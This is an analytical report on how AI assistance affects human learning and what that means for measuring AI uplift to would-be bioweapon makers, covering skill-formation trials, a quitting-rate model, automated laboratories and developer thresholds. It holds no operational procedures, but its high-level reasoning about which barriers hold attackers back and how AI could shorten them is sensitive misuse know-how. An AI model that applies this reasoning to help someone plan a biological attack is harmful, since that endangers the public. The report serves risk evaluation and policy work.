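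Much of this research began with a school experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group during practice but 17 per cent lower on the exam that followed. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did even better in practice and did not score detectably lower than the control group on the exam.

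#### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested people more like the participants in an uplift trial, because they had to learn something unfamiliar to finish a task. The participants were 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Both arms could search the web, and one also had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

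The AI arm averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other arm averaged 67 per cent, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (P = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. According to Anthropic, which ran the fellowship that supported the work, AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

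Counting finishers would have led to the opposite conclusion. All 26 people in the AI arm completed the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 without AI. That difference could easily be chance (two-sided P ≈ 0.11), but the gap was wider in a pilot with 20 people, where 90 per cent completed the tasks with AI and 60 per cent without. Much of the trouble in the pilot came from ordinary Python syntax, which the AI helped people get past but which was not part of the skill being tested. Shen and Tamkin therefore added syntax hints before the main study.

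Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
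| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33 per cent. But the groups are very small and people chose how to work, so the more able or more curious programmers may have asked better questions.

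The largest gap on the quiz was in debugging. The typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and the typical AI user only one, so AI users had less practice at working out what went wrong. However, the quiz had no questions that required writing code and came only minutes after the task, so it measured what people understood and doesn't show how well they could have used the library a month later.

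#### Fractions and reading

Much larger trials found an effect in the same direction on simpler tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total, each lasting about 15 minutes. The AI group practised with GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The group then lost access to the AI without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone.

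| Experiment | Solved without AI: control arm | Solved without AI: AI arm | Skipped: control arm | Skipped: AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second version | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first row exaggerates the harm. The team wanted to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, so it excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could easily solve that many. This excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control arm and only six of the 191 in the AI arm, so the study compared the stronger people in the control arm with nearly everyone in the AI arm. The team recognised the problem, and in the second version it based exclusions on a test taken before practice. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

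Some of the remaining harm reflects reduced effort. In each experiment, the extra skipping in the AI arm equals roughly half of the shortfall in problems solved. Participants received a flat fee and no penalty for skipping, so those who had grown used to instant answers had little reason to persist. A person determined to cause harm would have a stronger reason, so the results are better evidence about participants with little incentive than about how much a motivated person would have learned.

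### Separating ability from help

A score on one test is a noisy measure of skill, and people start at different levels. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to estimate the underlying change in ability. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again for about eight.

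Wu and colleagues randomly assigned people to solve puzzles with no help, with help that deducted 0.10 points per request, or with help that deducted 0.18 points per request. A solved puzzle earned one point. The help was simulated and always correct, and each request revealed the position of one object.

The team assumed that each person has an ability, θ, which makes their answers more accurate and their times shorter:

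accuracy = average accuracy + θ + error

log of time taken = average log time − θ + error

Ability after the practice period is ability before it plus a change, δ. With the team's estimates filled in, the model of that change is:

δ = 0.668 − 0.531 × θ before + 0.125 × solo share + error

Solo share is the proportion of time a person spent on each puzzle before first asking for help. Someone with average solo share and average starting ability gained 0.67 units of ability. Someone one standard deviation above average in solo share gained 0.79, and someone one standard deviation below gained 0.54. The coefficient on starting ability was negative, so people who started with lower ability improved more. When the team replaced solo share with the number of requests for help, the coefficient on requests was almost exactly zero. People who asked for a lot of help learned about as much as others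 with the same starting ability, but those who asked early learned less.

This fits the idea that trying first builds skill, but the evidence is weak. The interval for the solo-share coefficient runs from 0.002 to 0.246, and participants chose how long to try before asking for help. Those who found the puzzles hard may have asked sooner and would have learned less anyway.

The randomised comparison avoids that problem but provides even weaker evidence. The number of objects that people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The difference between cheap help and no help would have a P value of about 0.2 in a two-sided test. On the final puzzles, people who had received cheap help were as accurate as the others but took about 20 seconds longer than those who had received none.

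The experiment also shows how assisted scores can mislead. When Wu and colleagues used performance during practice to predict performance afterwards, the predictions were too high for people who had used help and too low for people who had not. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that, among 97 players of a game in which the goal is to hold as many discs as possible, those who scored higher with AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31). Weaker players may have relied on the AI more, so this does not show that AI made anyone worse, but a player's assisted score was still a poor guide to how well they would do alone.

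### Evidence that AI helps people learn

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in their trial of 211 undergraduates. Students who had been allowed to study with AI scored higher on tests without it. The immediate gain was 0.28 standard deviations, but students in the AI arm were more likely to break the rules of the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted doing so cuts the gain to 0.15. A week later, the gain was 0.21 (P = 0.068). This result narrowly misses significance but is more trustworthy because nobody broke the rules. Students in the AI arm also wrote slightly better essays without AI that day.

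Students who had AI write for them were carried by it. Their essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but a week later, without AI, they wrote essays that were 0.14 standard deviations worse. Students who had used AI mainly for explanations were still 0.24 standard deviations ahead of the control group on that later test. However, only 9 per cent of AI users, probably fewer than ten people, had purely delegated the writing.

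Contractor and Reyes also collected 14 other experiments on AI and learning, with an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of those experiments tested chatbots that developers had modified for teaching, so the average is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. Evidence from workplaces is mixed too. Customer-support agents kept part of their improvement when the AI system went down, and an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

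A recent attempt to repeat the fraction experiments found no clear harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested 704 people with an assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only on request. They also warned people that a test without AI would follow. During practice, people with the basic assistant solved 77 per cent of problems, compared with 68 per cent for those without AI. On the test, those who had practised with the basic assistant solved 62 per cent and those who had practised without AI solved 65 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from about 11 points worse with AI to 5 points better, so the result is consistent with the six-point loss that Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment.

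### Why the trials disagree

The most likely reason is that people who ask for an explanation still have to do some of the work themselves, while people who ask for an answer do not. In the second fraction experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of problems without the AI. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control arm. The groups had done about equally well before using the AI, which makes it less likely that the hint-seekers were better at fractions to begin with, though they may still have been more motivated.

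Contractor and Reyes found six trials that tested this more directly by randomly steering people towards one kind of use. In four of them, steering people away from delegation improved later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In another, a tutor that guided students did no better than ChatGPT, and in the last, written advice on using AI reduced copying without improving exam results. In a separate study by Maier and colleagues, some participants received short feedback after each problem on how much of the work they had handed over to the AI. This roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer and raised their odds of solving a test problem by 50%.

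Even so, Fan points out that these experiments randomise what the AI offers, not what people do with it. A person can copy a hint without thinking or carefully check a complete solution. The hypothesis that learning depends on who does the thinking is therefore well supported but not established.

How people spend the time they save probably also matters. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students with AI spent less of their study time writing and more reading. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to read anything the AI had written.

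The trials also tested different kinds of skill. A good explanation can teach someone how carbon capture works, the sort of thing Contractor and Reyes asked about. People get better at fractions and debugging mainly by doing them, so an AI that does the work for them takes away their practice. Much of the work in a dangerous project is closer to debugging than to a test of facts.

It is unclear how long the effects last. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they cannot say whether the harm would have lasted even an hour. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

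### Which quantity matters for misuse?

Educators usually care about unassisted skill because their students will have to manage without help. Someone assessing misuse can't assume that unassisted skill is what matters. The word "uplift" doesn't settle the question, because it specifies neither a study design nor the quantity a study estimates, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a paper from Los Alamos, argues that the definition should follow from an explicit model of the threat. An important part of that model is what help the person will have, and when.

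Suppose a task has two stages and a person must pass both. The table shows invented pass rates for a task done entirely on a computer and for one whose second stage depends on manual skill. (It assumes that the people who reach the second stage are equally able in every row.)

| | Pass the first stage | Pass the second stage | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer task** | | | |
| No AI | 40% | 40% | 16% |
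| AI throughout | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| AI for the first stage only | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| **Task that needs manual skill** | | | |
| No AI | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| AI helps with the plan only | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| AI also helps people practise | 80% | 15% | 12% |

#### Someone who has AI throughout

In the computer task, AI quadruples the number of people who finish but reduces how much they learn. People who did the first stage with AI would pass the second stage alone only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for people who had worked unaided. A trial that measured only unassisted skill would show that AI had made novices 10 percentage points worse, and would miss the increased danger from four times as many people finishing the task with AI.

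Assisted performance is the right measure for someone who will never have to work without the AI. Zhang and colleagues measured it and found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5 to over 17 per cent. Whether those novices could have solved the problems on their own afterwards doesn't matter for someone who will always have the AI's help.

Such a person might also learn less than the volunteers in these trials. Contractor and Reyes built a model of a student who values both the essay and the knowledge gained from writing it, and who delegates when the AI's essay is good enough. In the model, students who value the knowledge less delegate sooner. A person who wants only a harmful result would hand over everything they could, and could hand over more as AI agents take on whole tasks.

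If the human contributes almost nothing, a human trial may be unnecessary. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding an AI-only condition, which helps distinguish people who work with the model from people who merely pass on its output.

Unassisted skill still matters for catching the AI's mistakes, since a person being carried by the AI won't get past the ones they miss. Many people in the laboratory trial followed wrong plans for cloning, and the programmers who used AI were weakest at debugging. As models make fewer mistakes, a lack of skill will be less of a barrier.

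#### Someone who loses access midway

A developer may ban an account, or a model may start refusing once a request becomes more obviously dangerous. Neither can happen to someone who runs a downloaded model without safeguards on their own computer. In the table, losing the AI after the first stage cuts the completion rate from 64 to 24 per cent. This is still higher than the 16 per cent rate for people who never had AI, because more of those who had early help passed the first stage. Their unassisted pass rate on the second stage would have to fall from 40 to 20 per cent to cancel the advantage of the early help.

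Assessing someone who loses access to the AI partway through requires both measures, because assisted performance determines how far they get before the cut-off and unassisted skill determines how they manage afterwards. An AI that taught well would leave this person more dangerous than one that only gave answers, even if they got the same results with either AI while it was available.

Existing withdrawal trials probably underestimate what such a person would keep. Their final tests use new problems, and participants cannot consult the AI's earlier answers. Someone with a project of their own would still have the finished first stage, the plan and a record of every conversation, and could look for another model. A trial meant to represent loss of access should let people keep their notes and continue the same task. But most of the trials gave people AI for less than an hour, and months of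 reliance might leave someone less able to work alone than these participants were.

#### Someone who needs hand skill

A chatbot can write code for a person, but it can help with manual work such as pipetting only by teaching. The person's own skill therefore determines the result of the manual part of a task, even if the AI is available throughout. In the table, better planning alone raises completion from 4 to 8 per cent. Completion reaches 12 per cent only if the AI also improves people's manual skill.

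Hong and colleagues came close to measuring this. Their participants kept the AI until the end but had to do all the bench work themselves, so success at micropipetting or cell culture was largely their own. The very low completion rates in both arms suggest that a text-based assistant could do little to carry people through a whole laboratory project in 2025, although some participants failed because of bad plans rather than poor technique.

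The trials that found harm to learning are a poor guide to this kind of skill, because in all of them the AI could supply the finished answer and so remove the practice. A novice in a laboratory still has to repeat the movements, and good advice could make each repetition more useful. But the novice can leave it to the AI to work out why an experiment failed. A novice who does this after every failure may learn the movements and still be unable to troubleshoot alone.

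## Is faster learning the more relevant warning?

Anyone who has to do dangerous work by hand must first learn how, and may give up before they succeed. An AI system that shortened the learning could therefore increase the number who succeed, even if an eight-week trial showed no rise in completions. This argument for treating learning speed as the more relevant warning is strongest for impatient novices doing manual work, and much weaker for people who are already skilled and for work that AI can do itself.

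The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A lack of skill holds back many people who would do harm.
2. People give up if learning takes too long.
3. AI shortens the time they need.
4. Trials can detect the shorter time before completions rise.
5. Learning speed should therefore be a main warning signal.

### Does a lack of skill hold people back?

Both *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* and Zhang and colleagues treat a lack of skill or expertise as one of the main barriers to biological weapons. The best direct evidence for this is the internet arm of the laboratory trial, in which 71 of 76 people did not finish the core tasks despite having eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory.

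But those 76 people were volunteers. Someone who wants to cause harm may also lack materials, money or a laboratory, and then more skill would change nothing. CSIS points out that a model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges or fissile material. Nobody knows how many would-be attackers lack only skill. That assumption is plausible for biology, where the starting materials are common, and for computer attacks, which need little equipment, but it is weak for nuclear weapons.

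### A model of giving up

People do abandon hard tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues mention that some AI users in the laboratory trial gave up on cloning before the eight weeks ended. A determined attacker might be far more persistent than a volunteer, so we can't assume the second premise holds for everyone. A simple model shows to whom it applies.

Suppose everyone needs T weeks to succeed, and people quit at a constant weekly rate, r, until then. In a short time dt, the number of people still trying, N, falls by r × N × dt. The number therefore shrinks exponentially, and the share who last long enough to finish is:

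share who finish = exp(−rT)

If r is 0.10, slightly under 10 per cent of those still trying quit each week, and the average person would last ten weeks. The table shows what happens when AI halves the time needed from 40 weeks to 20.

| Quitting rate per week | Average time before quitting | Finish if it takes 40 weeks | Finish if it takes 20 weeks | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
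| 0.01 | 100 weeks | 67% | 82% | 1.2 | 15 |
| 0.035 | 29 weeks | 25% | 50% | 2.0 | 25 |
| 0.10 | 10 weeks | 1.8% | 13.5% | 7.4 | 12 |
| 0.30 | 3 weeks | 0.0006% | 0.25% | about 400 | 0.2 |

The ratio equals exp(r × weeks saved), where r is the weekly quitting rate, so faster learning has a larger proportional effect among people who are more likely to quit. Each week saved adds about 11 per cent to the number of finishers when r is 0.10, but only 1 per cent when r is 0.01.

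The gain in percentage points, by contrast, is largest for moderately patient people, because very impatient people nearly all quit even when the time is halved, and very patient people would mostly have finished anyway. The patient group in the first row gains slightly more points than the group with a rate of 0.10. Impatient people account for most of the extra finishers only if there are more of them to begin with. If 1,000 people have a quitting rate of 0.10 and 50 have a rate of 0.01, halving the time raises the number of finishers from 52 to 176, and 117 of the 124 extra finishers are impatient. There are probably more people with a passing wish to do harm than people who would work at it for a year, but nobody has counted either group.

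The laboratory trial gives a rough idea of how fast volunteers quit. In each arm, 64 people attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. If everyone else quit, the rate was about 0.02 per week. At that rate, cutting the time needed from 40 weeks to 20 would raise the share who finish from 45 to 67 per cent. Attackers might be more motivated than these volunteers, but nobody would be expecting them at a session, so their rate could be higher or lower.

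### What the model leaves out

Some of the time a project takes isn't spent learning. If 20 of the 40 weeks are spent obtaining materials and waiting for cells to grow, halving the learning time only reduces the total to 30 weeks. At a quitting rate of 0.10 per week, the share who finish then rises from 1.8 to 5 per cent, rather than to the 13.5 per cent expected if all 40 weeks were halved. Some people will never get the materials, which reduces the number of successes with or without AI.

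The risk of detection makes speed more important, because a longer project gives the authorities more time to find it. If they catch people at a constant weekly rate, that rate adds to r. A patient attacker with a weekly quitting rate of 0.01 and a weekly detection rate of 0.05 has a 9 per cent chance of finishing a project that takes 40 weeks and a 30 per cent chance of finishing one that takes 20. Speed could therefore matter a great deal even to patient attackers if they have to hide their work.

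A constant quitting rate is also unrealistic, because people probably quit most often before their first visible success. Suppose that success takes ten weeks, and that people quit at a rate of 0.10 per week until then and 0.01 per week for the remaining 30 weeks. About 27 per cent would finish. Cutting 20 weeks from the later period would raise this to 33 per cent, but cutting five weeks from the first period would raise it to 45 per cent. On this assumption, a novice's speed in getting a first result matters more than their speed afterwards, which is a reason to take early gains in a trial seriously.

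AI can also change the quitting rate. The number of people who finish depends only on the quitting rate r multiplied by the time needed T, so an AI system that halved the time but doubled the quitting rate would not change how many finish. This is plausible, because Zhang and colleagues estimated from participants' written responses that AI raised the share expressing frustration by 39 percentage points (interval 10 to 65), even though it improved accuracy. In the laboratory trial, however, the two arms reported similar frustration.

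Finally, the model takes the number of people who try as given. It doesn't account for people who stop wanting to do harm, or for those who try only because AI has made the task look easy.

### Does AI shorten the time, and would a trial show it?

There is little evidence for the third premise. In the laboratory trial, AI users finished cell culture about six days sooner, and in the RAND cyber trial, novices who succeeded were about twice as fast with AI, though this could be due to chance. No trial has followed novices for anything close to 40 weeks, so it is still a guess that AI would halve the time needed for a whole project.

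Neither result shows that people learned faster, because AI can also save time in other ways. Someone who gets a result in half the time is less likely to give up first, whether or not they learned faster. The distinction matters for the next project, because someone who learned faster may keep the skill, while someone who relied on the AI will need its help again. The argument so far therefore supports measuring time to success at least as much as it supports measuring learning.

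The length of trials supports the fourth premise. Suppose the task takes 40 weeks without AI and 20 with it, and everyone progresses at a steady pace. Nobody in either arm of an eight-week trial would finish, so counting finishers would show no uplift. But the people still trying would be a fifth of the way through without AI and two-fifths with it, a difference researchers could detect. Hong and colleagues reported something like this pattern. People in the AI arm made more progress through intermediate steps, but no more of them finished.

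However, progress is rarely steady, and a later bottleneck can make an early gain a false alarm. The premise holds for tasks that people learn gradually, but researchers usually won't know beforehand whether a task is of that kind.

### Skilled people may gain first

Researchers who measure how fast novices learn are studying the wrong group if people with scientific training are the greater danger. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific degrees, and the FBI concluded that a US government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

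Studies of novices may also give a warning too late. A trained person can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer, so a model could be useful to them well before it is useful to a novice. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices for this reason. They expect specialists to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. States may gain relatively less because they can already do so much, but a modest improvement could still matter more in a programme with its own staff, data and laboratories. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* makes a similar point about AI agents, which let experts test and refine far more designs than before.

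A large relative gain can add less danger than a small one. Suppose 1,000 novices and 20 trained people want to do harm. AI quadruples each novice's chance of success from 0.01 to 0.04 per cent, and raises each trained person's from 10 to 13 per cent. The expected number of successes rises by 0.3 among the novices and by 0.6 among the trained people. With 10,000 novices, the first figure would be 3, so which gain adds more danger depends on the size of each group.

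Speed is also a poor measure of what specialists gain. Someone who needs four weeks instead of 40 has little time to save. At a quitting rate of 0.10, halving four weeks to two raises the share who finish from 67 to 82 per cent, the same increase as for the patient novices in the table. An expert may benefit much more from becoming able to do something they couldn't do before, and a trial that timed experts on a task they could already do would not detect this.

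Whether skilled people gain first is unclear. Chan and colleagues describe how junior researchers used an AI system, CRISPR-GPT, to carry out successful gene-editing experiments, but their success doesn't show that they gained more than novices would have. Other trials had mixed results. Novices seemed to gain more than technical participants in the RAND cyber trial, but stronger pupils gained more than weaker ones in Sierra Leone.

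The objection applies more strongly to testing only novices than to using learning speed as a measure, because skilled people also have to learn things. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps between disciplines. These experts have a whole technique to learn and enough background to tell good advice from bad, so they may be the first people whose learning time AI shortens to a worrying degree. Measuring learning speed in people with partial training would give an earlier warning than measuring it in novices alone. For true specialists, the best they can achieve is probably a more useful measure.

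### AI may replace the learning

If an AI system can do a task, the person using it doesn't need to learn how. Learning could then slow down or stop while the danger increased.

#### Biology on a computer

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that this has already happened for some work. They studied 57 novices. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, sociology and film, answered written questions for two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Zhang and colleagues assigned each of these 47 to work with or without AI, usually on a single long task. AI users could choose among several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

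Zhang and colleagues reported a 4.16-fold gain in the odds of a correct answer, which means accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. The novices also had the advantage of more time, with up to 90 minutes per question compared with 15 to 30 minutes for the experts.

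Models often did better still without the novices:

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Practical biology research (LAB-Bench) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Hard questions from many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam) | 27.8% | 10.7% |

On the molecular biology test, novices could have nearly doubled their score by submitting a good model's answers unchanged. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices beat even the best model, which scored 21.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues think the back-and-forth between person and model helped on these more open-ended questions. But people had up to four hours and access to the web, while the models answered in one go. A few participants also found the questions posted online, so the researchers ended that test early.

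AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of problems, a long virology exercise. AI users scored 53 per cent and internet users 58 per cent. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, which may have left the AI with less to add. They also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence either way.

Participants recorded their best guess every 30 minutes. AI users' scores rose over time on most tests, while internet users' scores barely changed. AI users' scores may have risen because they got more help from the models, without learning much biology, even though a graph of the scores would look like faster learning. Their answers were longer and had the style of AI writing, which suggests that they often contained the models' own text, and those who deferred more to the models did better. The study didn't include a final test without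 AI, which would have helped to show how much they had learned.

The models in this study are now old. SecureBio's July 2026 *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on every knowledge test in the report. For questions like these, testing the model alone is now a better guide to what a novice can obtain than timing how fast the novice learns.

#### Biology in a laboratory

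Physical work is harder to hand over, but robots can do some of it. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), one task was to write a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA, a standard procedure. Nine biologists with programming experience averaged 0.20 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly in all ten simulated runs. An older model, o4-mini-high, wrote programs for a real robot, while a human assistant loaded them and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced the right DNA.

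Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 29 per cent. The experts' low scores partly reflect programming errors, so they don't show that the biologists were bad at the procedure itself. Still, the person beside the robot did not need to know how to write the program or measure out the liquids. Chan and colleagues also describe BioMARS, a two-armed robot system that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Cell culture showed the clearest gain in the laboratory trial, so a machine can already do the work that AI may have helped novices learn slightly faster.

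The most ambitious example is AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run it. In one demonstration, it stored a digital message in DNA and read it back, which took 11,382 hardware operations according to a Chinese news report, 江 (2026), *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people had built and configured the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it, dealt with a few breakdowns and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations also used only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals. Turner concludes that such laboratories can reduce the expertise their users need, but that AutoDNA does not show that novices can do dangerous work.

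Automated laboratories are also becoming easier to use. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and used it to improve a method of making proteins. GPT-5 cut the cost per gram by 40 per cent, according to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the work took about 36,000 tests, and that Ginkgo has since opened a robotic laboratory to outside researchers, with prices starting at $39 a run. At one point GPT-5 specified a negative amount of water, and technicians ran the experiments anyway at a slightly larger volume. A novice might not have known this was safe.

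Unnoticed mistakes are a bigger problem. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and mixed-up samples among the obstacles to automated biology. Sisson (2026) recounts in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that an early, widely reported result from an automated laboratory later needed correction. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues that people often confuse informational help with the ability to carry out experiments. It says agents are getting good at planning and controlling robots but still struggle with delicate handling, ambiguous results and open-ended troubleshooting.

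OpenAI has begun to test how much of this work a model can do alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without guidance, including recovering from mistakes. OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result.

In the quitting model, automation would have a far larger effect than faster learning. If a robotic laboratory could return a result in two weeks instead of 40, the share of people with a quitting rate of 0.10 who stayed long enough to get one would rise from 1.8 to 82 per cent. This increase would show up in a measure of time to success but not in a measure of learning, because it involves no learning.

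The user would face a different barrier because the laboratory's operator can refuse an order. Turner recommends that operators screen proposed experiments before running them. AutoDNA's existing checks are for mistakes, such as measuring a sample before it is in the instrument, and would not detect misuse. Someone who wanted to avoid an operator would have to buy and maintain the robots or do the work by hand. Learning speed is therefore still a useful signal for manual work that people can't safely send to someone else.

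### Faster learning is also what teachers want

Faster learning can come from a good biology tutor or from a model that helps people make weapons, and the skills involved overlap heavily. The Los Alamos researchers say their experiment, in which novices used bacteria to make a harmless product, resembles both legitimate and illegitimate work. Chan and colleagues note that biological research and weapons development often use the same materials and technology. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum expects AI agents that coordinate whole biological workflows to bring significant scientific benefits and also to make dangerous capabilities more accessible.

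A signal is useful only if it appears more often when there is danger than when there isn't. Suppose four out of 20 new models would make dangerous work feasible for novices. All four speed up laboratory learning, but so do 12 of the other 16. An alarm based on learning speed would go off for 16 models, of which four, or 25 per cent, are dangerous. It would catch every dangerous model, but a model it flagged would be only slightly more likely to be dangerous than one picked at random, for which the chance is 20 per cent.

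Counting how many people finish has some of the same problem, because uplift trials use harmless tasks. A novice who finishes a cell culture task has learned something useful in medicine. The problem is worse for learning speed, which is a more general ability. Many models will help people improve at pipetting, but far fewer will get them through a long sequence of difficult tasks.

Researchers could make the signal more specific by comparing how much AI speeds up learning on different tasks. If AI cut learning time by 20 per cent for ordinary laboratory skills but by 60 per cent for a skill that mainly matters for weapons, the difference would be more worrying than either figure. Researchers would need harmless tasks that stand in for the weapons skill, and these may be hard to find because so many of the steps in making a biological weapon are ordinary biology. The comparison would also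 miss a model that sped up the learning of every skill equally, even if that included the one skill an attacker lacked.

Learning speed is better suited to choosing which models to test more closely than to deciding which ones to restrict. If fast learning automatically led to restrictions, developers would have a reason to make their models worse teachers, and students would lose more than attackers, who could turn to downloaded models. If it led only to a harder test, a false alarm would mean running that test unnecessarily. CSIS recommends that evaluators also ask whether a capability strengthens defence, and faster training for people who detect outbreaks or develop vaccines would count in a model's favour.

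## How to build these measures into trials and thresholds

Measures of partial progress and learning speed can affect a decision only if somebody has agreed to act on them. AI developers publish policies that set thresholds, which are capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. The thresholds for helping novices are vague enough to allow almost any measure. This leaves room for better measures but also lets a developer pick the one it prefers.

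### Thresholds for helping novices

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons. This describes a finished weapon, so completion is the natural measure. But Anthropic does not define "significantly", so a model could meet the threshold by doubling the number of people who succeed or by halving the time they need.

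OpenAI's commitment on "meaningful counterfactual assistance" doesn't refer to completion or speed. Google's April 2025 commitment, quoted by Vaccaro and colleagues, concerns help with "high impact cyber attacks" and doesn't refer to them either.

Anthropic uses speed in its threshold for automated AI research, which its models could reach by doubling the rate of AI progress. It adds that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for AI research might be sensible, to trigger milder safeguards. A threshold for partial progress in biology would apply the same idea.

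For some models, a warning that they can help novices would now come too late. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help people make known weapons, and Anthropic released it with expanded biological safeguards. A trial with novices could still show how much harm those safeguards have to prevent, and what to expect when downloadable models without safeguards become as capable.

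### What developers have measured

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI help with harmful tasks, most of them run by AI developers. Most graded written plans or answers. Only Meta used completion as its outcome, in a cybersecurity challenge with 62 volunteers, and only OpenAI recorded time. Four of the nine reports omit the number of participants, and only OpenAI shared its data.

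More recent trials have used partial measures. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for people using the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol, so counting complete protocols would not have shown the improvement. But Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 by 1.0 failures, even though it is newer. Mythos Preview's lead of 1.3 over Opus 4.5 is not much larger than that, so some of it could be noise.

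In November, Anthropic used a measure of speed for Claude Mythos 5.2, this time with expert teams. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These figures are guesses, not measurements from a comparison group. They would also rise if teams wrote more elaborate reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the time saved was on plans that would probably fail.

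Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but complains that nobody knows what number would have triggered it. The complaint is fair, because Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

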